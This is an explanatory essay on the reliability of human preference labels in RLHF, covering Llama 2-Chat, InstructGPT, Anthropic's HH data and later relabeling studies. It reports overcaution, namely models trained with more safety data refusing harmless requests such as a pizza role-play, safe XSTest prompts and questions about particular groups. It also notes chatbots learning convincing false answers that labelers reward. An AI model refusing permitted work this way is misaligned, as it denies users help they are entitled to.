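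The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. As they came in, Meta trained better reward models and versions of Llama 2-Chat, and used the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat to produce answers for labelers to compare. A reward model can quickly become less accurate on kinds of answers that were not in its training data, so Meta needed comparisons of the newest model's answers. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added labelers and the existing ones got faster. The last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons.

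Over those weeks, labelers marked a much larger share of choices "negligibly better / unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues think this happened because the models improved, so labelers more often had to choose between two equally good answers. Similarly, Anthropic's final preference model predicted 74% of labelers' choices in the base data but only 67% in the online data, which came from better models.

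But other things changed at the same time. Meta had asked labelers to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many of the labelers were new. All of this could have made labelers less sure of their choices even if one answer was clearly better.

Meta's scale can't separate these explanations because "negligibly better" and "unsure" share a step. It makes little difference which answer the labeler picks if both are equally good, but if the labeler can't tell which of two medical answers is true, one of them may be dangerous. A separate button for "I can't judge this" would have shown how often labelers couldn't judge which answer was better.

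Labelers had to choose even when they were unsure, and people with no good reason to prefer either answer may fall back on something visible, such as length. If 60% of these choices went to the longer answer, a reward model trained on them would learn to score longer answers about 0.4 points higher. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided some of this risk by dropping close calls. Meta would have lost more by doing so, since near-ties were becoming more common as the batches grew, and some of them must have contained useful information about small differences between good answers.

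### How preference strength changed the loss

With the margin m that Meta's researchers added for stronger preferences, the reward model's loss becomes

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

The chosen answer now has to lead by m more points to get the same loss. The researchers tried two sets of margins.

| Strength of preference | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
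| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and the labeler marked it "significantly better". The loss is 0.13 without a margin, 0.31 with the small margin and 1.31 with the large one, so a larger margin pushes the model harder to widen the lead. If the labeler had marked the pair as a near-tie, the margin would be zero and the loss would stay at 0.13.

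The margins improved accuracy only slightly. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model's average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin helped a little more on clear preferences but did slightly worse than no margin on near-ties. Margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes, which worried the researchers because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

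A margin makes sense if confident labelers are more often right, as they probably are on most questions, but it backfires when many are confidently wrong. In the earlier example, 80% of labels went to a fluent wrong answer, and the best-fitting lead for that answer was 1.4 points. If every labeler, right or wrong, marked their choice "significantly better", the small margin would raise that lead to 2.2 points and the large margin to 4.1. Touvron and colleagues did not measure how often confident choices were correct. Anthropic avoided this problem with margins by ignoring preference strength in the comparisons it kept.

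### What Meta's safety filter removed

In the safety task, labelers also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of pairs in Meta's safety dataset, the chosen answer was safe and the other was not. Both answers were safe in 47% of pairs and unsafe in 35%.

Labelers therefore gave both answers the same safety label in 82% of the pairs, and their choices in those pairs depended on finer judgments, such as which of two unsafe answers was less bad. From the 35% of pairs with no safe answer, the reward model could learn which answer was worse, but without an example of a good reply, similarly to Anthropic's later red-teaming turns.

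Touvron and colleagues excluded from the dataset any pair in which the labeler chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, because they believed that people would also prefer the safer answer. They do not report how many pairs they excluded.

Many of these pairs were probably mistakes. A labeler who was supposed to choose the safest answer but picked one they had marked unsafe may have clicked the wrong button, or picked the harmful answer out of habit, as Anthropic's workers might have done. Leaving out these pairs removes errors that would otherwise reward harmful answers, and it doesn't require a second labeler. It also removes errors that labelers share, as long as they recognize which answer is unsafe.

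But the filter also removes real disagreement. Suppose a novelist asks for a villain's threatening letter, and one answer contains the letter while the other is a refusal. A labeler might mark the letter unsafe because the guidelines seem to forbid threats, but still prefer it because no real person is in danger. The filter discards that choice, along with evidence that the guideline may be too strict. The recorded labels would be the same if the labeler had clicked the wrong button.

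If a labeler wrongly marks the letter unsafe, the filter also removes the pair when the labeler chooses the letter but keeps it when the labeler chooses the refusal. Suppose Meta collected 1,000 comparisons like this one. In 500 of them, the labeler marks the letter unsafe but still chooses it 200 times. In the other 500, the labeler considers both answers safe and chooses the letter 350 times. The letter wins 550 of the 1,000 comparisons before filtering, but only 350 of the remaining 800, or 44%, afterward. The reward model therefore learns to favor the refusal, even though labelers chose the letter in most of the original comparisons.

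The real effects were probably smaller than this, because Meta had told labelers to choose the safest answer, and few would knowingly have chosen a less safe one. Still, Meta could have checked a sample of the removed pairs to find out how many were mistakes. If most of them concerned fiction, jokes or medical questions, it could have revised the guidelines on those subjects.

Filtering also changes how confident the reward model becomes. If labelers had chosen the unsafe answer in 5% of a group of similar pairs, the best-fitting lead for the safe answer would have been about 2.9 points. After the filter, the safe answer wins every time, so there is no best-fitting lead because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. In practice the lead stays finite because Meta trained for only one pass over the data. Extreme confidence is fine when the unsafe answer gives bomb-making instructions, but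 less welcome when the safety label itself was doubtful.

Meta used the safety labels a second time, in an extra loss term that trained the reward model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. On Meta's test set, this term raised the share of answers labeled unsafe that the model recognized from 73% to 90%. Because the term relied on the safety labels, a wrong one could mislead the model even when the labeler had chosen the right answer.

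### More safety data and more false refusals

If labelers marked too many harmless answers unsafe, the finished model would probably refuse harmless requests. In the Meta experiment described earlier, these false refusals rose from one to eight on ordinary prompts as the researchers added safety data. On the 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, they rose from about 32 (15%) to about 57 (27%).

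In an example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, then suggests going for a slice after work. Five versions of the model, trained with up to half of the safety data, accepted. The version trained with all of it declined and said it was inappropriate to call something an abomination when other people might enjoy it.

The safety filter, which discarded the choices in which a labeler preferred an answer marked unsafe, may have contributed to this result, but the researchers changed only the amount of safety data and did not compare filtered with unfiltered data. They also write that they followed their procedure for supervised fine-tuning in this experiment, so it is unclear how much the comparisons influenced the result.

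The false refusals may also have had other causes. The lowest rate on the borderline prompts was already 15%. If that was the model with no added safety data, as seems likely, more than half of the refusals at the highest rate might have occurred anyway. Touvron and colleagues found that a technique called context distillation also caused false refusals. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collected the model's answer, and then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This could make the model refuse harmless requests more often, so they used it only on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers.

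To isolate the filter's effect, Meta could have trained two safety reward models, one with the discarded pairs and one without, and used each to train a chatbot in the same way. If the chatbot from the filtered data refused more of the 210 borderline prompts, the filter would be at least partly responsible. Meta would also have to check whether the chatbot from the unfiltered data gave more harmful answers, since some of the discarded pairs were presumably real mistakes.

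### Meta's manual review

Meta also had content managers review labelers' work by hand and approve what it would use for training. They checked that each text fit the conversation so far, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and stayed within the safety rules. They could fix small problems themselves. If a text needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback for the labeler.

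Such a review can catch individual mistakes before they reach the model, like an answer that ignores half of the question. It also makes the work more uniform. Reviewers could edit an answer's structure and style, and labelers who wanted approval had a reason to write the way reviewers liked. If the reviewers preferred long or cautious answers, that preference could have spread to everyone whose work they checked.

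These criteria suit the answers that labelers wrote for supervised fine-tuning, but a criterion such as correct spelling makes little sense for a choice between two answers. Touvron and colleagues do not state whether the reviewers also checked comparisons. At two minutes each, reviewing the 27,540 fine-tuning examples would take about 900 hours, and reviewing all 1.4 million comparisons about 47,000 hours.

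Meta moved more of its labeling effort to comparisons after its researchers examined 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written. If the reviewers checked only written answers, this change moved most of the labeling to work that nobody reviewed by hand.

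## The agreement figures and what they can show

Most comparisons had only one label, so the companies had to measure agreement separately. The people compared and the tasks they did differed from company to company, and Meta used a different statistic from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | People compared | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | Model answers | 72.6% ± 1.5 agreement rate |
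| InstructGPT | Held-out labelers with each other | Model answers | 77.3% ± 1.3 agreement rate |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 320 comparisons from the test data | About 63% agreement rate |
| Llama 2-Chat | Three labelers per pair | Which of two finished models gave the more helpful answer | Gwet's AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Llama 2-Chat and rivals | Three labelers per answer | Safety of answers to about 2,000 provocative prompts | Gwet's AC1/AC2 of 0.70 to 0.95, with an average AC2 of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat |

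OpenAI's held-out labelers came from the same vendors as its other labelers but produced no training data and did not take the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues consider both agreement rates quite high for such a complex task. They do not report how many items the rates cover or how they counted ties.

Bai and colleagues call their 63% agreement poor compared with OpenAI's results. With only about 320 comparisons, chance alone could move this figure by some 5 points in either direction. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's preference model predicted workers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

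Meta's agreement figures come from evaluations of finished models, not from its training data. In the helpfulness evaluation, labelers compared an answer from Llama 2-Chat with one from another model, such as ChatGPT or Falcon, on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In the safety evaluation, they rated single answers from 1, a severe violation, to 5, safe and very helpful.

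Touvron and colleagues give no agreement rate for the 1.4 million training comparisons. They report only that labelers agreed more often when the two answers were clearly different. Agreement may well have been lower than in the helpfulness evaluation, because both answers in a training pair came from versions of Meta's own model and a growing share of the pairs were near-ties.

### How Gwet's AC2 works

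Like Cohen's kappa, Gwet's statistics discount matches expected by chance. The simpler one, AC1, is for categories with no order, such as safe and unsafe:

AC1 = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the agreement rate and c is an estimate of how often people would agree by chance. With two categories, c = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that labelers put in one of them.

Cohen's kappa has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labelers who each call a share π of answers unsafe, its estimate is π² + (1 − π)². This and AC1's estimate add up to 1, so AC1's estimate is low whenever kappa's is high. Gwet proposed AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) because kappa can be strangely low when people agree about almost everything.

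Suppose two labelers each recognize 60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. They judge two models, one that gives unsafe answers 4% of the time and one that gives them 40% of the time.

| | 4% of answers unsafe | 40% of answers unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 94% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The labelers are equally skilled in both cases, but kappa is higher for the second model and AC1 is higher for the first.

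Touvron and colleagues saw the same pattern as in the AC1 row. Their agreement scores for safety were lower for models that often broke the rules, such as Vicuna, and higher for models that rarely did, such as Llama 2-Chat. The 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat broke the rules in about 4% of its answers. The average of 0.92 may therefore be high largely because the model rarely broke the rules. In the example's first column, AC1 is 0.94, yet when one labeler flags an answer, the other flags it only about a third of the time. Meta's high score does not show that its labelers agreed about which answers were unsafe.

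AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for ratings that are close together. With quadratic weights, a common choice, ratings two steps apart on a seven-point scale get 89% of full credit. "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" are two steps apart, so they earn the same credit as "A is much better" and "A is slightly better", even though the labelers prefer opposite answers in the first case and the same answer in the second. Touvron and colleagues do not report their weights, but any weights that depend only on distance have this effect. An AC2 of 0.5 therefore can't be converted into the share of pairs on which Meta's labelers preferred the same answer.

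### Why the figures cannot be ranked

If labelers pick the first and second answer equally often, they agree by chance 50% of the time. On Meta's scale, OpenAI's 72.6% agreement then becomes an AC1 of 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26. OpenAI's converted figure is in the middle of Meta's range for helpfulness, but the similarity means little because Meta's labelers could also answer "about the same" and Meta counted near matches as partial agreement.

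Different chance-corrected statistics are not interchangeable either. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters' judgments about schizoid personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On a common scale for describing kappa, the first would be "moderate" agreement and the second "substantial". According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, these terms are inappropriate for AC1 because its values cannot be compared with kappa's.

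Even the two plain percentages measure different things. OpenAI compared labelers with each other, while Anthropic compared its researchers with crowdworkers it had not selected for agreement. OpenAI's earlier summary project found 77% agreement between researchers and labelers, which is more comparable to Anthropic's 63%. But those labelers had trained on the researchers' choices, and both groups judged summaries rather than open-ended conversations.

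Agreement also depends heavily on the answers being compared. Meta's agreement scores for helpfulness were near the bottom of their range when the two models were evenly matched, like Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT, and near the top when one was clearly better, as when Llama 2-Chat 34B faced Falcon. A company could therefore raise its agreement figure by testing a good model against a bad one, without getting better labels. Using more labelers wouldn't necessarily change the figure, since Meta tried five per pair instead of three and found no significant difference.

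### What 72.6% agreement implies about errors

The agreement formula from the background section, 1 − 2e(1−e)(1−ρ), gives an error rate for OpenAI's training labelers that depends on how correlated their errors were. Each labeler was wrong about 16% of the time if the errors were independent, and about 35% of the time if the correlation was 0.4.

Both values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation and the formula assumes that every pair has a correct answer and that all labelers are equally accurate. Under these assumptions, the correlation could not have been above about 0.45, because at any error rate a higher correlation would have made labelers agree more than 72.6% of the time. This limit applies to the average over all pairs, so labelers could still have made identical errors on one kind of question, such as obscure points of etymology.

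Labelers who made no errors could also agree 72.6% of the time. This would happen if they all chose the better answer on about 45% of the pairs and picked at random on the rest because both answers were equally good.

The held-out labelers' higher agreement rate is just as hard to interpret. They may have been more accurate, since 77.3% agreement implies an error rate of 13% if errors are independent. They may have been wrong 16% of the time, like the training labelers in the first calculation, but with a correlation of about 0.17 between their errors. Or they may have judged easier pairs. The difference is somewhat surprising, because the labelers OpenAI had screened agreed with each other less than those it had not screened. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it.

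### OpenAI's tests with unfamiliar labelers

OpenAI's held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on the quirks of the training team or on the screening test. It is weaker evidence about subtle mistakes, because GPT-3's failures were often obvious. Any blind spots shared by people at the same vendors would also have affected both groups.

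Ouyang and colleagues report agreement among training labelers and among held-out labelers, but not between the two groups. If the groups had error rates of 16% and 13% respectively, and all errors were independent, a training labeler and a held-out labeler would have agreed on about 75% of the pairs they both judged. A much lower figure would have suggested that each group had its own labeling habits.

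In a second test, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups' choices and used it to predict the fifth group's, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% (± 0.4) of the choices of labelers they had trained on and 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices of those they had not.

The gap of 2.8 points suggests that the reward models had learned some habits of particular labelers that did not carry over to others. The gap is fairly small, so most of what they had learned did carry over, but that could include mistakes. If 80% of the labelers in every group chose the fluent but false etymology of "gaol", a reward model that learned to favor it would correctly predict 80% of the choices in each group, whether or not it had trained on that group. Learning a mistake that is equally common in all five groups therefore raises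 the model's accuracy without widening the gap.

These accuracies also have a ceiling. If a share p of labelers prefer one of two answers, no model can predict a randomly chosen labeler's choice more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. With overall agreement of 72.6%, the best possible accuracy is between 72.6%, if labelers are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and about 84%, if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The accuracy of OpenAI's reward models was close to the lower figure. If agreement and accuracy were measured on similar pairs, either labelers were evenly split on a large share of them, or the models had not learned some patterns in the labelers' choices, which might have reflected good judgment, shared mistakes or both.

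### Anthropic's comparisons with its researchers

Anthropic's largest preference model agreed most with the workers, as expected of a model trained to predict their choices. But it also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which is consistent with random errors averaging out.

The improvement was small, though. Suppose the researchers were wrong 10% of the time and the workers 34%, with independent errors, which would produce the observed 63% agreement. A model that had learned the correct answer to every question would then have agreed with the researchers 90% of the time. Anthropic's model agreed with them far less often. It may have been a poor predictor on these difficult comparisons, or many of the workers' disagreements with the researchers may not have been random, and the model may have learned those too.

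The sample is too small to show that the improvement was real, and the test cannot detect mistakes that researchers and workers share.

Bai and colleagues also tested their preference models on comparisons they had written for an earlier project to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The preference model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. Google researchers had reported an average of 75% for people on the same test. Here too, a model trained on imperfect labels seems to have done better than a typical person.

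This test can reveal a mistake that the workers shared, as long as the researchers didn't share it too. It revealed the three confident errors mentioned earlier, in which the preference model scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst one, the polished answer explained American presidential elections but gave the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as at least 250. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. Three errors in the same direction are a warning sign, but they can't show what the workers would have chosen, because nobody reports giving them these pairs.

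### Why splitting Anthropic's data was not enough

Anthropic tested its preference models by splitting the data between two of them, using one to guide training and the other to score the results. Larger models were more robust than smaller ones in this test, but Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models might fail in the same way.

Anthropic's method makes this more likely because it split its comparisons in half, whereas OpenAI split its labelers into groups. About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's data at one stage, so the same prolific workers probably contributed heavily to both halves. If one of them always rewarded bulleted lists, both preference models could have learned to do the same. OpenAI's method would have exposed such a habit, at least if it was confined to one group.

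Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which workers compare versions of the assistant from different stages of training. Workers preferred the later versions, but by less than the preference model had predicted. The test can catch an assistant that has learned to score well on the preference model in ways that people don't like. But an assistant that has learned to give false answers that workers find convincing will do well with both the preference model and the workers.

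The preference models trained only on helpfulness data were also well calibrated: when a model gave an answer a 70% chance of winning, workers chose it about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the scores as predictions of people's preferences, provided the crowdworkers represent those people well. Calibration does not make the preferences correct. If 80% of workers choose a false answer, a perfectly calibrated model will give that answer an 80% chance of winning.

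### Meta's accuracy by strength of preference

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch and checked how often its reward models predicted the labeler's choice. Their accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen answer.

| Strength of preference | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
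| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip on near-ties. Touvron and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on similar answers to labelers' subjectivity and reliance on fine distinctions. This makes sense, and it suggests that many of these labels contain little a model could learn. The overall average of 63.2% implies that at least a third of the helpfulness pairs were in the two weakest categories, near-ties and slight preferences, which must have lowered the average considerably.

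The 80.7% is the rate at which the model predicted strong preferences, not the rate at which those preferences were correct. The same labelers made the choices and rated their strength, so a labeler who firmly believed a false answer could have marked it "significantly better". If others did the same, the model would learn to predict these choices well. The 94.3% for safety needs further caution because Meta had excluded pairs in which the labeler chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, and a good safety model would have failed to predict those choices.

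Touvron and colleagues test how often their reward model matches the labelers' choices, so a model that becomes better at predicting a mistake the labelers share will score higher while making the chatbot worse. They argue that ranking two answers is an unambiguous task, and that a better reward model therefore directly improves the chatbot, other things being equal. That is true if "better" means choosing the right answer more often, rather than agreeing with the labelers more often.

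In one of two checks that relied less on its own labelers, Meta compared its reward models' scores with those of a more general reward model, trained on various open-source preference data, and had not seen them diverge. This is a better test for shared error than a random split of one company's data, because other people supplied the general model's labels. But Meta also trained its own reward models on some open-source data, and if people everywhere tend to like long answers, both kinds of model would reward length.

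Touvron and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. GPT-4 chose the latest Llama 2-Chat more than 60% of the time, a less favorable result than Meta's reward models gave. The researchers had expected this, since a model trained on Meta's preferences may give higher scores to a chatbot trained to satisfy them. On Meta's held-out helpfulness pairs, GPT-4 predicted 58.6% of the labelers' choices, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own model. Meta's model had therefore learned something specific to Meta's data, though this might have been the guidelines rather than a bias.

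### What disagreement between labelers contains

More recent datasets with several labels per comparison let researchers examine the disagreements themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately, for about 12,000 pairs. The study counted a pair as diverging if labelers preferred different answers and at least one labeler had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

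They then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. The most common ones, along with errors, were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

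The percentages are rough because the categories were developed on only 100 pairs from each dataset and checked on another 50 from each. Still, differences in taste and in how people understood the request were much more common than factual errors or broken answers. One person asking whether to give a gold or a silver necklace might want 350 words of advice, and another might want 50.

If OpenAI's labelers disagreed for similar reasons, the 16% error rate calculated above is too high, even if their errors were independent. If only a quarter of their disagreements came from mistakes, and the rest from taste or unclear prompts, the error rate would be under 4%. Screening out labelers who disagree would then mostly remove people with unusual tastes, and adding more labels would produce the average taste rather than a more accurate answer.

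That estimate would be too optimistic if the labelers also shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues studied only pairs on which people disagreed. If all four labelers had believed the same false etymology, the pair would have counted as high agreement and been left out of the sample. The share of errors among disagreements therefore doesn't measure how many errors the labelers had in common.

Ordinary reward models also tend to hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores for each answer. When labelers agreed on a preference, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When some labelers strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34 points, compared with 0.86 for pairs that most labelers considered tied. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to favor one side's preference almost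 as strongly as if everyone had agreed. The researchers identified divided opinion better with reward models that predict a range of scores instead of a single one, but training these requires several people's labels for the same answers, which OpenAI mostly did not have. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that multiple labels would help identify where people disagree.

Comparing groups of labelers can reveal disagreements that agreement figures for a single group don't show. In the guideline experiment by Lee and colleagues, crowdworkers rated how humanlike replies were, using guidelines from one of two pairs of researchers. Kappa was 0.19 among crowdworkers using the first pair's guidelines and 0.30 among those using the second pair's, but only 0.09 between crowdworkers using different guidelines. Lee and colleagues also cite SummEval, a 2021 study in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well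 with each other about the quality of summaries, and experts agreed well with each other, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

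## Wrong and doubtful labels in the released Anthropic data

Estimates by researchers outside Anthropic of the share of suspect labels in the HH data range from about 5% to 39%. They differ so much mainly because the researchers checked the labels against different things, such as reward models, the labels of similar conversations or an AI judge. None of the researchers compared the original labels with new human labels for a large random sample, which would be the most direct test.

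The data contains 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, and about 73% of it concerns helpfulness. A typical pair is one conversation with two final answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the harmlessness data, the red-teamer picked the more harmful answer, but the less harmful one is marked "chosen".

### What the chosen answers contain

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) give the broadest review of the data's content. They read 400 harmlessness conversations to develop categories, then classified the chosen answers in a random tenth of the harmlessness data (about 4,200 answers).

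| Category | Share | What the chosen answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful and gives advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Makes no sense, misunderstands, repeats the question or asks for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Complies with the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a group |

Chehbouni and colleagues judged only whether the chosen answer was acceptable, not whether the rejected one was better, so their 43.7% is not the share of labels that are wrong. If a red-teamer asked how to cheat on an exam and both answers explained how, the labeler still had to choose one, and it may well have been the less harmful of the two. The researchers call this an "illusion of choice". Meta's safety dataset has the same problem, since its labelers marked both answers unsafe in 35% of the pairs.

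Correctly labeling the better of two bad answers can still make a model worse, because many developers first fine-tune the model to imitate the chosen answers. If the sample is representative, almost nine in ten of the chosen harmlessness answers are harmful or useless.

Sorting the answers into categories takes judgment. One researcher classified each answer, and when the team classified 400 of them again, agreement between the two rounds was only 0.50 by Cohen's kappa. In one disputed case, the assistant said it would prefer a protest movement to be less confrontational, which one researcher considered harmful and another acceptable. But the totals for each category barely changed, so they are more reliable than any single classification.

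The team also used software to examine the wording of the whole dataset. Words about food, such as "oregano", were typical of the helpfulness data, while slurs and words about crime were typical of the harmlessness data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" in helpfulness prompts. The red-teaming prompts fell into ten groups, including drugs, theft, privacy and one of irrelevant prompts, such as whether time flows only forward. The dataset doesn't record how serious each harm is, so training gives a pair about alphabet soup as much weight as one about violent crime.

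### Models trained on the data

To find out what a model learns from these pairs, Chehbouni and colleagues took three older language models without extensive safety training. They trained a separate version of each on the helpfulness data alone, on the full HH data, and on a filtered version that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first fine-tuned on the chosen answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

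They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that can look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, and collected 25 answers to each prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
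| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more, but some of these refusals were probably confusion. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The Pythia model trained on the full data replied that it was sorry but didn't understand the question when asked how to terminate a contract. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's answers after training on the full data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. The researchers think the models learned this from the many unhelpful chosen answers, which seems likely.

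Refusals also depended on whom a question was about. In a second test with safe questions about different groups, the GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of questions that mentioned African Americans and 20% that mentioned older people. Filtering out the identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group. But the filter also removed 6,724 training pairs, about 4% of the total, and the models then refused fewer unsafe prompts too, so some of the improvement may have come from having less harmlessness data.

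This pattern can arise even if every label is correct. If people mention a group mostly when they are red-teaming, and the less harmful answer is usually a refusal, the model will learn to refuse questions about that group. More labelers would not help, because the problem comes from which conversations the dataset contains.

### New labels for 720 pairs

Relabeling is a more direct way to look for doubtful choices. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students judge 360 helpfulness and 360 harmlessness pairs in two formats. In one, students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and marked how much better it was. Two students judged each pair, and the same students used both formats at different times. The instructions deliberately left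 "quality" undefined.

| | Separate scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both students had the same preference, or both had none | 54% | 59% |
| Students preferred opposite answers | 14% | 19% |
| Cohen's kappa for preferences, weighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In a weighted kappa, it counts as partial agreement when one student had a preference and the other had none. Agreement was similar in the two formats, so the researchers found no support for the common belief that people compare answers more reliably than they score them.

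The students could answer "neither", which makes their agreement look lower than in studies that force a choice. About 20% of their direct choices were "neither", which implies that both students gave that answer on about 9% of pairs. When both had a preference, they agreed about 72% of the time, almost the same as OpenAI's labelers, although the two groups judged different material.

The students were not very consistent with themselves either. When the researchers derived a preference from a student's separate scores and compared it with the same student's direct choice, the two matched 60% of the time and favored opposite answers 12% of the time. The two formats also caused strong disagreement on different pairs, with only about a quarter in common. This suggests that few of the pairs are inherently ambiguous, and that much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers ask the question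 and from the person's judgment at that moment.

Dsouza and Kovatchev do not report how often the new labels matched Anthropic's, so their agreement figures measure only how well the students agreed with each other, not whether the original labels were right. Someone else could compare the two sets, because each pair came with an original label and the new labels are public. The comparison would be imperfect, since the students judged general quality, while Anthropic's labelers judged either helpfulness or harm and had to continue the conversation with one of the answers.

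### Eight reward models and 160 checked pairs

A year earlier, in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had compared the original labels with the scores of eight reward models that did well on the RewardBench benchmark. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All pairs |
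|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On about 26% of the pairs, at most three of the models agreed with the label. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that many labels are unreliable. To find out why, they drew 40 pairs from each row of the table and had three people judge them. The judges could say that one answer was better, or that both were good or both bad, and they explained their decisions.

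One of the pairs that all eight models rejected begins with a user asking what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs. The rejected answer recommends a dog bed, a pillow or toys. The original labeler may have enjoyed the joke, but the rejected answer plainly answers the question better.

The choice in another pair is mostly a matter of taste. A user asks for more suggestions for a visit to San Diego. The chosen answer proposes Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one proposes shopping and craft beer. Yeh and colleagues point out that the better choice depends on what the visitor likes. One could still fault the label, because the assistant had already suggested the zoo.

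When all eight models preferred the answer labeled as rejected, the three people usually did too. The models' votes are therefore useful for finding pairs to recheck, but they don't establish that a quarter of the dataset is wrong.

### Why reward models can be wrong together

If eight reward models were each wrong on a quarter of all pairs, and their errors were independent, all eight would disagree with a correct label only about once in 65,000 pairs, so unanimous disagreement would be close to proof that the label was wrong. But if the models make the same errors, all eight could disagree with up to a quarter of the correct labels.

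According to Yeh and colleagues' descriptions, seven of the eight models in this committee build on Llama 3 or Mistral, and six learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. Those six may therefore have learned to favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-4. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to detailed answers, these models could reject the label of a person who sensibly chose a short one.

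Five of the committee's eight models also trained on the HH data, which could hide errors. If Anthropic's labelers tended to prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, these five could have learned the same preference and would then agree with the bad labels. So the committee can both flag good labels and miss bad ones, and these mistakes don't necessarily cancel out.

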